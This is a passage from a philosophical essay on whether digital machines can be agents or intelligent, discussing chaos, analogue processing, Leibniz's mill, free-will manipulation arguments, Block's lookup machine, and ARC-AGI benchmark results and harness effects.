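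Rounding errors limit how long a digital computer can track a chaotic system. For example, suppose a number x between 0 and 1 is repeatedly replaced with 4x(1 − x). An error in x roughly doubles at each step on average, so a computer that keeps fifteen decimal places follows the true path for about fifty steps and then diverges from it. But a second physical copy of a chaotic system would also diverge from the first, because no two copies start exactly alike. A weather model cannot predict whether it will rain in Lisbon on a given day next year, but it can produce a year of weather that would be normal for Lisbon. As with Turing's analyser, a computer can behave like systems of a certain kind even if it cannot predict a particular one.

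Landgrebe and Smith would answer that a machine can produce output like a complex system's without being one. That is true, but it matters only if a machine must be a complex system to be intelligent. Jonathan Simon, a philosopher and one of Campero's co-authors, argues that if coping with the world requires complete models of the complex systems in it, people do not cope, since they have no such models of the weather or of each other. If coping requires less, he argues, the lack of complete models does not show that a computer cannot cope. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the argument Simon attacks is flawed, but they deny making it and return to the limits of engineering.

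The premise about engineering is the doubtful one, because developers train and test a language model without any mathematical model that predicts its answer to a new question. Landgrebe and Smith do not count the result as intelligent, because they define intelligence as dealing suddenly and appropriately with a new kind of situation, without trial and error. Language models may not meet that definition. If so, the objection is that they cannot handle new situations. That claim has to be tested, and chaos might at most explain why they fail.

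### How much information does an experience contain?

Knight tries to settle the matter by counting bits. He estimates the information needed to specify everything a person can sense at one instant: 25,000 bits for vision, 320 for hearing, 40 each for smell and taste, and 150,000 for touch. He rounds the total up to 200,000. At 15 such "frames" a second, a 100-year life contains 47.3 billion frames, or about 9.46 × 10¹⁵ bits. He estimates the brain's capacity by multiplying 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each and 4.7 bits per synapse, which gives about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits. On these figures, a lifetime of experience requires 3.4 times as much information as the brain can store.

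Knight counts every frame of a person's life because he thinks each conscious state depends on all the earlier ones. A sip of red wine is surprising if the last sip was white but not if it was red, even though the sensation at that instant is the same. He infers that specifying an experience requires the whole sequence of frames before it, whether or not the person remembers them.

This inference fails. A bank balance depends on every deposit and withdrawal since the account was opened, but the bank can store it as a single number, because many different histories lead to the same balance. To produce the surprise in the wine example, a brain only has to retain one bit, recording whether the last sip was red or white, rather than a frame of 200,000. Knight's starting principle, that distinguishable experiences need distinguishable brain states, is reasonable. But to get his total from it,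 he would have to show that a different smell for a fifteenth of a second at the age of three makes a distinguishable difference to experience at ninety, and that the same is true of every other frame and combination of frames.

Knight's result is also sensitive to his assumptions. The number of bits required grows with age, and on his figures it would not exceed the brain's capacity until about age thirty. For vision, he divides the size of a compressed video frame by about ten to allow for further redundancy, but he makes no such reduction for touch. Dividing the figure for touch by ten as well would give about 40,000 bits per frame and 1.9 × 10¹⁵ bits for the whole life, which is less than his estimate of capacity. Knight accepts that estimates of capacity may be badly wrong.

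Even a sound version of the argument would not favour analogue brains over digital machines. The figure of 4.7 bits reflects how many synapse strengths can be distinguished, so it limits an analogue brain as much as a digital one. A machine could also have more memory than a brain. Knight's 9.46 × 10¹⁵ bits are about 1,200 terabytes, which would fit easily in a large data centre. Turing thought that 10⁹ bits would probably be enough to play the imitation game, at least against a blind man.

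### Is analogue processing necessary in itself?

Someone could grant that a digital machine can match everything a brain puts out and still hold that the brain's way of doing it matters. Campero and colleagues help to place this claim. They sort fourteen objections to digital consciousness by level, meaning whether the objection concerns a system's inputs and outputs, the method that connects them, or the physical structure that carries out the method. They also sort them by force. The weakest objections challenge the theory that computation is what makes a system conscious, without ruling out a conscious digital machine. Stronger ones imply that such a machine would be very hard to build, and the strongest imply that it is impossible. Some of their classifications are:

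| Objection | Level | What it implies for digital consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's chaotic interaction with its surroundings is not computable | Inputs and outputs | Impossible |
| The computation would take far too long | Inputs and outputs | Very hard |
| Physical time matters, and not just the order of steps | Method | Still possible |
| Analogue processing is necessary | Method | Impossible |
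| Electromagnetic fields in the brain are necessary | Physical structure | Impossible |
| Biological organisation is too complex and integrated | Physical structure | Very hard |

The authors disagree with each other about how good these objections are. They accept that brains rely on analogue processing, and they mention the sense of smell, where the exact timing of spikes may be critically important. But this evidence does not help decide whether analogue processing is indispensable in itself or is the brain's means of carrying out a function that digital circuits could also carry out. More evidence that neurons use graded signals would not help either.

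In support of the stronger view, Campero and colleagues cite Pour-El and Richards for the claim that analogue computers can solve some equations that discrete systems cannot. Weihrauch's analysis makes that doubtful for any analogue computer that someone could build and read. Campero and colleagues also say that it "remains to be seen" whether brains compute anything beyond the reach of digital machines. Even if analogue processing turned out to be necessary, the objection would not apply to AI on analogue chips. It also would not refute the idea that minds are computational, since analogue computation is still computation.

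These arguments concern consciousness, and a conclusion about agency needs a further premise. Integrated information theory illustrates this. It holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure, and some of its supporters conclude that digital computers cannot be conscious. But the theory also implies that a network without feedback loops is not conscious, even though such a network can in principle produce any behaviour that a network with feedback can. A defender of the theory should therefore expect that an unconscious machine could behave outwardly just as a person does, and would need a separate argument to show that the machine lacked agency.

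The simplest such premise is that only conscious beings can act, which is close to Rehak's view. It would exclude digital machines if they cannot be conscious, but it would probably also exclude Jaeger's bacterium and perhaps Chai and Railton's sponge larva. A weaker premise is that only conscious beings can be responsible, perhaps because blame is pointless or unfair when its target cannot feel anything. Under this premise, a digital machine that cannot be conscious could still act, but it would not deserve blame for its acts.

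A defender could also leave consciousness out and argue that agency itself needs analogue processing. They would have to find some part of agency that works only with quantities that rise and fall with what they represent. Planning is an unpromising candidate, since a navigation program can choose the shorter of two roads by comparing numerals. Physical time is a better one. Pausing a program doesn't change what it computes, but an agent in the world must act at the right time as well as in the right order, as a driver must when braking to avoid a crash. However, digital controllers in cars and aircraft already do this, so the requirement limits how engineers can build a digital agent but doesn't rule one out.

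### The advantages of exact copying

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that being digital is a great advantage for learning. His argument builds on *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), which distinguishes two ways of running a neural network. Digital hardware lets developers run the same weights on many machines, so what a network has learned survives when any one machine breaks. Hinton calls such knowledge immortal. In what he calls mortal computation, a network learns to exploit the peculiarities of one analogue device, so its weights are of little use in any other device and its knowledge is lost when the device fails. Brains are mortal in this sense, because one person's synapse strengths would be useless in another person's brain.

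In 2022 Hinton thought mortal computation might be worth pursuing, because analogue hardware could run large networks on very little power. In talks from 2023 onwards he put more emphasis on how much less efficiently analogue devices share knowledge than digital ones. A thousand digital copies of a network can each read different documents and work out how their weights should change. The copies then average the changes and all apply the average, so each one learns from all the documents. This works because the copies are identical. A change that improves one network could easily damage another with different connections. Analogue devices differ slightly from each other, so they have to share knowledge more indirectly, for example by training one network to imitate another's answers. People also have to share knowledge indirectly. A student who hears a sentence has to work out what to learn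 from it, and even a long lecture contains very little information compared with changes to billions of weights.

On this account, the advantage comes from the same rounding that made digital machines seem inferior to brains. Copies stay identical because their circuits ignore small differences in voltage. Hinton's critics can reasonably object to how much electricity these machines use, and Jaeger counts the separation of software from hardware as a difference between machines and organisms. But Jaeger and Hinton could both be right, since Jaeger is concerned with agency and Hinton with learning. Because people can copy a machine exactly, it might learn far more than any person could and still have no goals of its own.

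## Is a machine only a cog moved by something outside it?

The spring in a clock drives one cog, which pushes the next, and so on to the hands, so each cog passes on motion that it did not start. A cog helps to tell the time only inside a clock, where a clockmaker decided what it would do. Someone who says that a computer moves as cogs do could therefore mean that it consists entirely of parts that push one another, that everything it does began outside it, or that it has a function only because people designed it to have one. These three claims are separate, since a river, for example, has outside causes but no designer.

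The image of a machine as a cog doesn't seem to come from any one author. The closest wording may be in Wyard's *Machines and Beings*, which contrasts systems that start causal chains with systems that are only "players" in them. The comparison is fair as a description of hardware. Babbage's Analytical Engine would have stored its numbers on wheels and cards, and Turing pointed out that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, apart from speed and storage. A large enough collection of wheels could therefore do, very slowly, whatever a modern chip does.

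### Leibniz's mill

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made the classic argument from parts in 1714, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* recounts. He asked readers to imagine a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as if into a windmill. The visitor would find only "parts pushing one another" and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, not to a machine.

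The usual reply is that something false of every part may be true of the whole. A single neuron also only receives signals and passes them on, so a visitor to an enlarged brain would be just as disappointed. In *Embodied Robotics and Emergent Behaviors*, on the Counterbalance website, Wyard makes a similar reply using a simple robot. The robot has two light sensors at the front, each wired to the rear wheel on the opposite side, and more light sends more power to the wheel. If the robot veers left of a lamp, its right sensor receives more light and speeds up the left wheel, which turns the robot back. The robot seeks light although no sensor, motor or wheel does, and Wyard thinks it is obviously wrong to deny this on the grounds that the parts don't.

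This shows that Leibniz's inference is not valid as it stands, but his conclusion could still be true. A patient visitor could work out from the wiring why the robot approaches the lamp, but Leibniz thought that examining moving parts would never explain a perception. His deeper argument, which the robot example does not address, is that a perception brings many things together in a single "I", so whatever perceives must be truly one. He concluded that matter cannot perceive, because it is endlessly divisible and therefore never truly one. To reject this argument, one has to deny that a perceiver must be indivisible, perhaps by saying that many parts organised in the right way are unified enough to perceive.

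However, Leibniz's argument applies to brains as much as to mills. He did say that artificial machines could not have the true unity that people have, but that was because he believed each person has an indivisible soul. Someone who believes that brains do the thinking can't use his argument against computers alone. The argument is also about perception, so it applies to agency only if we also assume that nothing can act without perceiving.

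### Wyard's argument from outside causes

Wyard accepts that wholes can do what their parts cannot. His objection to computers as agents concerns the causes of what they do. He argues that computers are deterministic because they are digital, so an observer can reliably trace anything they do, after the fact, to the programmer, a stimulus from the environment or both. He defines a machine as a system whose behavior can be traced to outside causes in this way. He looks for agency where causal chains disappear, for all practical purposes, inside a complex object. By this test, he finds a huge gulf between even the lower animals and the most powerful computers, and he considers Deep Blue no more an agent than an everyday PC.

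The argument is that digital machines are deterministic and that deterministic machines are moved by something outside them. The light-seeking robot is a useful test because it contains no digital computation. The power to its wheels rises and falls with the light, so it is analogue in Lewis and Maley's sense. Apart from friction and electrical noise, it is also deterministic, and its movements can be traced to the lamp and to whoever connected the wires. Like a water wheel, it has outside causes without being digital. Yet Wyard is more generous to this robot than to Deep Blue. He asks whether it has a goal, and even an intention, and remarks that it certainly behaves as if it does. It is hard to see why traceable causes should count decisively against a chess computer but not against a robot with two sensors and two motors.

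Turing also described what he called a digital computer with a random element. One of its instructions might be to throw a die and put the resulting number into store 1000. If the die or its electronic equivalent is truly random, the program and the other inputs do not determine what the machine will do. The machine is still digital because it stores the result as a numeral. Turing added that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because one that bases its choices on the digits of π looks much the same.

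Wyard could answer that the die is outside the digital system. That is reasonable for a die on a table but less so for a noisy component on the same circuit board. He would be on firmer ground if he said that chance doesn't turn a machine into an agent, since a cog that slips at random isn't acting. Turing himself declined to call such a machine free. (Whether a random draw could ever form part of a choice bears mainly on responsibility.)

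The last test case is a person. *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* (McKenna, 2014) defines determinism as the thesis that the facts at any time in the remote past, together with the laws of nature, entail everything that happens afterwards. If determinism is true, every human act has sufficient causes from before the agent's birth. Nobody knows whether it is true, but it would not make people digital.

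| System | Digital? | Deterministic? | Do its causes lead outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Light-seeking robot, ignoring noise | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computer with a true source of chance inside it | Yes | No | Only as far as the chance event |
| Person, if determinism is true | No | Yes | Yes |

So a system can be either digital or deterministic without being both. That leaves Wyard's argument resting on traceability. He admits that some might call his test a cheap trick, because people may count as agents under it only while scientists don't understand how brains work. He doubts that more knowledge would make human agency disappear, but by his definition a good enough brain scanner could turn people into machines without changing anything about them.

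The test also gives an awkward result for trained networks, whose billions of weights nobody can follow in any useful way. Wyard could reply that engineers can record and replay every operation of a digital computer, which they can't do with a brain. That difference is real, but the record would lead from an answer back to the weights, which are inside the system, and only from there to the training data and the developers. We can trace a person's act in much the same way, first to their character and then to their genes and upbringing.

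In *Techniques for Identifying Agency*, Wyard suggests another measure, the freedom of a system's parts to move relative to one another. Three struts joined in a triangle are rigid, so a push on one moves them all. Four joined struts can change shape, so changes can occur within the system. A train of gears does badly by this measure because the position of one wheel fixes the positions of all the rest, but in a computer's memory one digit can change while its neighbours stay the same. Wyard means mechanical freedom, and a chip has no moving joints, but the brain's neurons don't work by moving on joints either.

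### Must an agent be a first cause?

Wyard's demand that agents start causal chains resembles the ultimacy condition in philosophy. As McKenna states it, a person acts freely only if they contribute a necessary cause of the act, and no conditions sufficient for that cause ever existed independently of them. No one could meet this condition if determinism were true. McKenna accepts that freedom may require this, but he objects to using the condition as a premise because it merely expresses the intuition that determinism and freedom conflict.

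Compatibilists hold that free will and moral responsibility are possible even if determinism is true. On their view, an act with a long causal history can still be a person's own if the causes work through the person in the right way. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) summarizes the best-known account, Harry Frankfurt's, in which people have desires about their own desires. Someone may want both to exercise and to relax, and want the desire to exercise to win. If that person is free to choose which desire prevails, the resulting act is free. Other compatibilists require a stable pattern of responding to reasons. A cog meets neither condition, since it has no desires and turns the same way whatever reasons there are to stop.

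List defends a pragmatic account of free will that covers AI systems. He argues that free will requires goal-directed agency, alternative possibilities and control over one's actions. A system has these if nobody can adequately explain its behaviour without assuming them, even if its underlying algorithm is deterministic. He compares this with how a judge distinguishes a premeditated crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. The judge does not ask whether the criminal controlled everything that formed his character, since nobody would be guilty by that standard.

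Incompatibilists reject all such accounts. Margaret Boden and Aaron Sloman claimed that AI offered a new understanding of free action that would remove its conflict with science, and a critic named Fisher replied that it could not. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Fisher's Argument*, he held that scientific knowledge requires necessity and free action requires possibility. If Fisher is right, neither a deterministic computer nor a person in a deterministic world ever acts freely. To separate people from computers on these grounds, one would have to show that human acts are undetermined and say what people have beyond that, since engineers can make a computer undetermined by adding a component.

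### Lovelace's objection

Lovelace put the point about causes in terms of originality, writing that the Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing considered two variants of this objection. The first was that machines never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, or come from following well-known general principles. He answered the second, that machines never take us by surprise, by saying that they surprised him very often, usually because he had calculated hastily what they would do. He thought people believed otherwise because they assumed that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

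The reply that machines can surprise us is correct but limited. A programmer can know every instruction without knowing the result, so a machine that does only what we order may still do something we do not expect. But dice and the weather also surprise us, and they originate nothing. Turing expected his critic to say that the surprise came from a creative act by the observer and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act. That is true, but it leaves open whether the machine deserves any credit.

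Turing's discussion of learning is a better reply. He proposed to build a simple "child machine" and educate it, partly with reward and punishment signals. It would be designed to become less likely to repeat whatever shortly preceded a punishment, and more likely to repeat whatever preceded a reward. He described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and compared it to looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try 51, 52 and so on, or pick numbers at random, until one reaches 81. The searcher can recognise the answer without knowing it beforehand, as can the teacher of a learning machine. So Lovelace's remark that the engine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform does not describe such a machine well.

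Turing also compared minds to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that soon dies away, but in a pile above the critical size the disturbance keeps growing. He suggested that most minds give back less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few produce a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could do the same. He didn't claim that the comparison proved anything, but it illustrates how an outside trigger may explain very little about what follows. In a train of gears, nearly everything of interest about the last wheel's motion comes from the first wheel and the sizes of the wheels between. A supercritical pile also needs a neutron to start the reaction, but the size of the explosion depends on the pile.

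A defender of the cog view can still say, correctly, that the training data, the rewards and the learning rule all came from outside the machine. But a child's language and schooling also come from outside, and we still credit the grown child with ideas.

### Agents that somebody designed

Perhaps it matters most that somebody made the machine to behave as it does. Engineers intend their products to act in certain ways, whereas parents don't design their children's characters. Philosophers have examined this difference closely, mostly through thought experiments about people. Richard Taylor imagined a physiologist who pushes buttons to make him will to raise a hand, to kick or to pull a trigger. Nothing stops Taylor from doing what he wills, but he called this "the perfect description of a puppet".

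Derk Pereboom extended this into an argument with four cases, which McKenna summarises. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons and meets the main compatibilist conditions for acting freely.

1. Neuroscientists use a radio-like device to produce each of Plum's mental states, moment by moment.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to weigh reasons in an often selfish way, but cannot control him directly.
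3. Plum's home and community trained him to be that selfish when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world.

Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next. He concludes that if Plum is not responsible in the first case, Plum is not responsible in the last, so determinism rules out responsibility.

In Alfred Mele's case, nobody interferes with the agent after he is created. Diana, who knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact state, assembles a fertilised egg so that thirty years later the resulting man, Ernie, will perform a certain act. Ernie grows up healthy and self-controlled, thinks the matter over, and does what she planned. *Aborting the zygote argument* (Kearns, 2011) quotes the argument Mele builds on this case. The first premise is that Ernie is not free, because of how he came to exist. The second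 is that his origin does not differ significantly from that of any normal person in a deterministic world. It follows that nobody in such a world is free. Mele thought an incompatibilist might defend the first premise by comparing Diana to designers who program a robot's responses.

These arguments support the view that machines are cogs less than they seem to. They conclude that nobody in a deterministic world is free, while the cog view contrasts machines with people. To keep that contrast, a defender has to say that design removes freedom but ordinary causes do not. Kearns argues that if determinism alone makes Ernie unfree, Diana's plan is irrelevant, but if her plan is needed, Ernie differs from people nobody planned, and Mele's conclusion about ordinary people does not follow.

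The defender would choose the second option, but it is hard to explain why a plan should matter so much. Mele imagines another universe in which the same egg forms naturally and Ernie lives the same life in every detail. Ernie has no say over his origin in either universe. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* discusses a case by Xiaofei Liu that also removes the planner. In it, a machine that no agent designed or controls emits random radio signals that shape Plum as he grows up. If this Plum seems no more responsible than the one whom the scientists programmed, the scientists' intentions were not what undermined the programmed Plum's responsibility.

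Compatibilists have two ways to answer Pereboom. A "soft-line" reply accepts that the manipulated Plum is not responsible and looks for a difference between him and an ordinary person. Demetriou's *The Soft-line Solution* takes this approach. According to McKenna, one worry she and others have raised is that moment-by-moment control bypasses Plum's own agency altogether. McKenna prefers a "hard-line" reply, because an opponent can usually revise the example to remove the difference. He starts from the fourth case, in which Plum can feel remorse, gratitude and pride like anyone else. Whether that Plum is responsible is an open question unless one has already decided that determinism rules out responsibility. If the cases really are alike, the question should be equally open in the first case. This result is modest, and McKenna admits that presenting the cases in Pereboom's order also has some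 intuitive force.

Cyr argues that nobody chooses the character they start life with, so if acting from an unchosen character ruled out freedom, no one could ever become free. In one of Mele's stories, psychologists replace the values of Beth, a kind woman, with a killer's while she sleeps, and she then wholeheartedly murders her neighbour. Cyr's position seems to have the uncomfortable implication that she acts freely. But the story disturbs us largely because Beth already had a character, which she had worked for years to improve. A new machine has no earlier character for its designers to erase, and in that respect it is more like a newborn child than like Beth.

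Even if Pereboom and Mele are right, they show only that Plum and Ernie are not free or morally responsible. Ernie still deliberates, reaches a judgement and acts on it, which is far more than a cog does. Only constant outside control, as in Taylor's example and Pereboom's first case, gives much reason to say that the person isn't acting. So having a designer may be a reason not to blame a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine is not an agent.

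### Hand-written programs and trained networks

The cog analogy works best for a machine under direct control, such as a model aeroplane that turns when someone moves a stick. It also suits a simple tax program fairly well, since the program only applies its author's earlier decisions. The author's reasons or the tax law explain why a taxpayer received an allowance.

The analogy already fits Deep Blue less well. People wrote its program, but they did not choose its moves against Kasparov. To explain a particular move, we have to look at the positions the machine searched and how it scored them. That does not make Deep Blue an agent, but it does show that a program can be written by hand without merely transmitting its author's decisions.

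The claim about design is even weaker for a trained network. Diana could deduce Ernie's act thirty years ahead, whereas developers have to test a network to find out what it does. They are more like the community that trained Plum in Pereboom's third case, though they have much more influence than any community, because they can start again with different data or adjust the weights directly. The network also has a function in a product that other people designed, much as a clerk has a function in an office, but people who complain of being cogs in an organisation do not usually mean that they have stopped being agents.

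The claim about causes is true of a trained network, except where its hardware adds real randomness, but it may be equally true of people. The claim about parts is true of both. To show that a network is only a cog, a critic must therefore examine what happens between input and output and show that it lacks something agents have, such as understanding, plans or purposes. Showing that a network is unlike a cog doesn't make it an agent, because a hurricane isn't much like a cog either and nobody thinks it acts. A defender of machine agency must therefore examine the same processes and show that they include what agents have.

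## Is efficient computation the same as intelligence?

According to step 4 of the argument, programs often succeed, but their success is due to efficiency. Nadin (2018) argues in *Machine intelligence* that AI automates tasks associated with intelligence without being intelligent itself. In computer science, calling an algorithm efficient means only that it needs little time and memory for a problem of a given size.

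Suppose a clerk has to put 1,000 names in alphabetical order. Comparing every name with every other name takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n names, or 499,500. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and then combines the halves by repeatedly taking whichever of the two front names comes first. This takes roughly n log₂ n comparisons, or about 10,000. Merge sort usually needs extra memory for the combined list, but for a million names it takes about 20 million comparisons instead of 500 billion. Both methods produce the same list. John von Neumann needed intelligence to invent merge sort, but nobody would say that a clerk showed more intelligence just by following its steps.

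Chess programs can also become faster without choosing better moves. If each player has 35 possible moves at every turn, a program that looks six turns ahead has to score 35⁶ final positions, or about 1.8 billion. Alpha-beta pruning skips many of them. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it ignores the other replies to that move. If it examines the best moves first, it scores only 2 × 35³ − 1 positions, or 85,749, and still chooses a move with the same score.

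### Deep Blue

Deep Blue ran a search of this kind on hundreds of special-purpose chips, examining more than 100 million positions a second. It beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019) attributes the win mainly to speed, because a computer can search billions of moves in the time a person takes to search perhaps hundreds. The American Scholar adds that good players rely on recognising similarities to positions they have seen before, whereas Deep Blue largely analysed each position from scratch. Much of its chess knowledge came from people, including grandmasters who helped prepare its opening moves.

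Deep Blue is therefore a good example for step 4, but later chess programs fit it less well. American Scientist reports that DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned to play chess at grandmaster level in nine hours by playing against itself. It then beat a leading conventional program while searching about a thousandth as many positions per second. Its neural network had learned which moves were worth examining, which is closer to the recognition that Deep Blue lacked.

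American Scientist still denies that any of these machines is "the slightest bit intelligent". Yet the article also says that intelligence has no scientific definition, and it instead ranks machines by what they can learn. Such a ranking cannot show where intelligence begins. The American Scholar is more consistent in holding that a computer, like a hammer, is neither intelligent nor stupid. But the comparison is weaker for AlphaZero than for Deep Blue, because AlphaZero, unlike a hammer, gets better with practice.

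### A machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds conversations purely by looking things up. Programmers with unlimited time list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. An interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on for an hour.

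This machine would do well in Turing's imitation game, but Block claims it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. We might think he was a genius until we learned his method. Block concludes that giving sensible answers is not enough for intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces them.

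This conclusion gives step 4 only limited support. Block denies that his argument would rule out intelligence in every machine that intelligent people build. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, he says, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own even if the parents worked hard to produce it. He is arguing against the idea that behaviour alone defines intelligence, and he admits that he cannot say exactly what richness of processing his machine lacks.

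The machine can reply quickly if the programmers arrange the conversations as a branching tree, because each reply then takes little more work than reading the interrogator's sentence and following the matching branch. But storing all the conversations would take too much memory. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are 30¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 characters, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷. Most of these are gibberish, but restricting the list to meaningful sentences does not help much. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 sentences.

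No physical machine could store such a table. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) estimates that an interrogator limited to 500 characters at a time, mostly in common words, could still send about 10³⁶⁷ different messages in a single turn. The observable universe contains only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit of volume far smaller than any atom. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair reply to someone who defines intelligence as the ability to converse, but Turing probably did not mean to define it that way. The imaginary table also gives us no reason to suspect that an actual machine is using one. A language model that converses sensibly for an hour must be doing something else, because it has far too few weights to hold the table.

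Perhaps part of being intelligent is not needing the table. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, held that intelligence has to avert the explosive growth of search, in which each extra step of a problem multiplies the work. Block points out that anyone who adds this requirement to the definition of intelligence has accepted his main point, because the definition then refers to how a system works internally. He also asks what "avert" means. A cleverly compressed table might count as intelligent if it means only postponing the explosion for long enough, but people might not count if it means avoiding the explosion altogether, since our brains may only postpone it.

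McDermott also replies that the table might be intelligent after all. Suppose scientists had a working computer model of a human mind. An automatic procedure could turn the model into a table that gave the same answers, without anyone thinking up the replies. If the model was intelligent, McDermott argues, we can't assume that the table isn't, because it would be an optimised version of the same program. However, a table of products that replaces a multiplication program does not multiply when someone looks up 7 × 8. The multiplying happened earlier, when the program filled in the table. Any thinking may likewise have happened when the model was turned into a table. Even so, this version of the example has no programmer who thought of the pun, and that programmer was a large part of what made Block's conclusion so convincing.

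### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself to learn chess, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019 that skill of this kind is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can obtain almost any amount of it by supplying enough data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, each task contributes the following to a system's intelligence:

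generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is the information it receives while learning. If two people start with the same knowledge and learn a new card game equally well, one after five hands and the other after fifty, the first has shown more intelligence. Deep Blue would score very low, because nearly all its skill came from what people had built into it.

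Chollet does define intelligence as a kind of efficiency, but he means needing little experience to learn, whereas merge sort is efficient because it needs few comparisons. A program can run fast without learning anything, and a system that learns from little experience may need an enormous amount of computation. On Chollet's definition, Step 4's contrast between efficiency and intelligence therefore makes sense only if "efficiency" means computational efficiency.

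Chollet also published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, used brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations and solved only about 20% of the puzzles.

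Systems have since come close to solving the whole set, but the foundation doubts that efficient learning explains all of this progress. Developers can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles and then train it on the solutions. In Chollet's terms, this training adds to the model's priors, which the percentage of correct answers does not reflect. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' usual colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test.

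### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to make such shortcuts harder. It consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has a few actions available, and must discover the rules and the goal by playing. To prevent success by luck, the designers required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and a system takes a actions, its score is (h/a)², with h/a capped at 1.15. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and thinking between actions does not affect the score.

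By the scores as revised in April, the best frontier model at ARC-AGI-3's release was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a second one. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. With the second harness, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Once frontier systems had worked out a game's rules, they generally played about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had expected them to need much more exploration than people even when they solved a game. Astra also wrote itself notes in a shorthand that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next.

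The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than those used for the official scores.

Astra used few actions, but its result is hard to explain as efficient computation because the computation was expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game spread over the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they completed, and it estimates that the electricity to match a tester's brain activity would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

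On Chollet's definition, this is strong evidence that Astra has some intelligence. It is weaker evidence of how much, because counting actions measures only the experience gained within a game. Astra also had whatever it learned in training, and nobody has measured how much of that was relevant. People have childhood experience of handling objects and playing games, which is also hard to measure. Nadin could therefore still object that the test understates what Astra was given, but no longer that Astra merely repeats a routine someone wrote for the task.

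### Why two harnesses give such different scores

With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it becomes too long. In July, the official harness discarded a model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI found that month that changing both settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

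Memory matters even more for Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also warns against comparing the 99.9% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

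A person who forgot all her thoughts after each move and had to rely on a notebook would play badly, but we would not conclude that she was a slow learner. The standard harness makes Astra look less capable than it is in this respect. A harness can also overstate a model's intelligence. In early tests, researchers built harnesses using three of the public games and then tried them on other games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Some of the credit for the improvement belongs to the people who wrote the harness, just as some of the credit for Block's machine belongs to its programmers.

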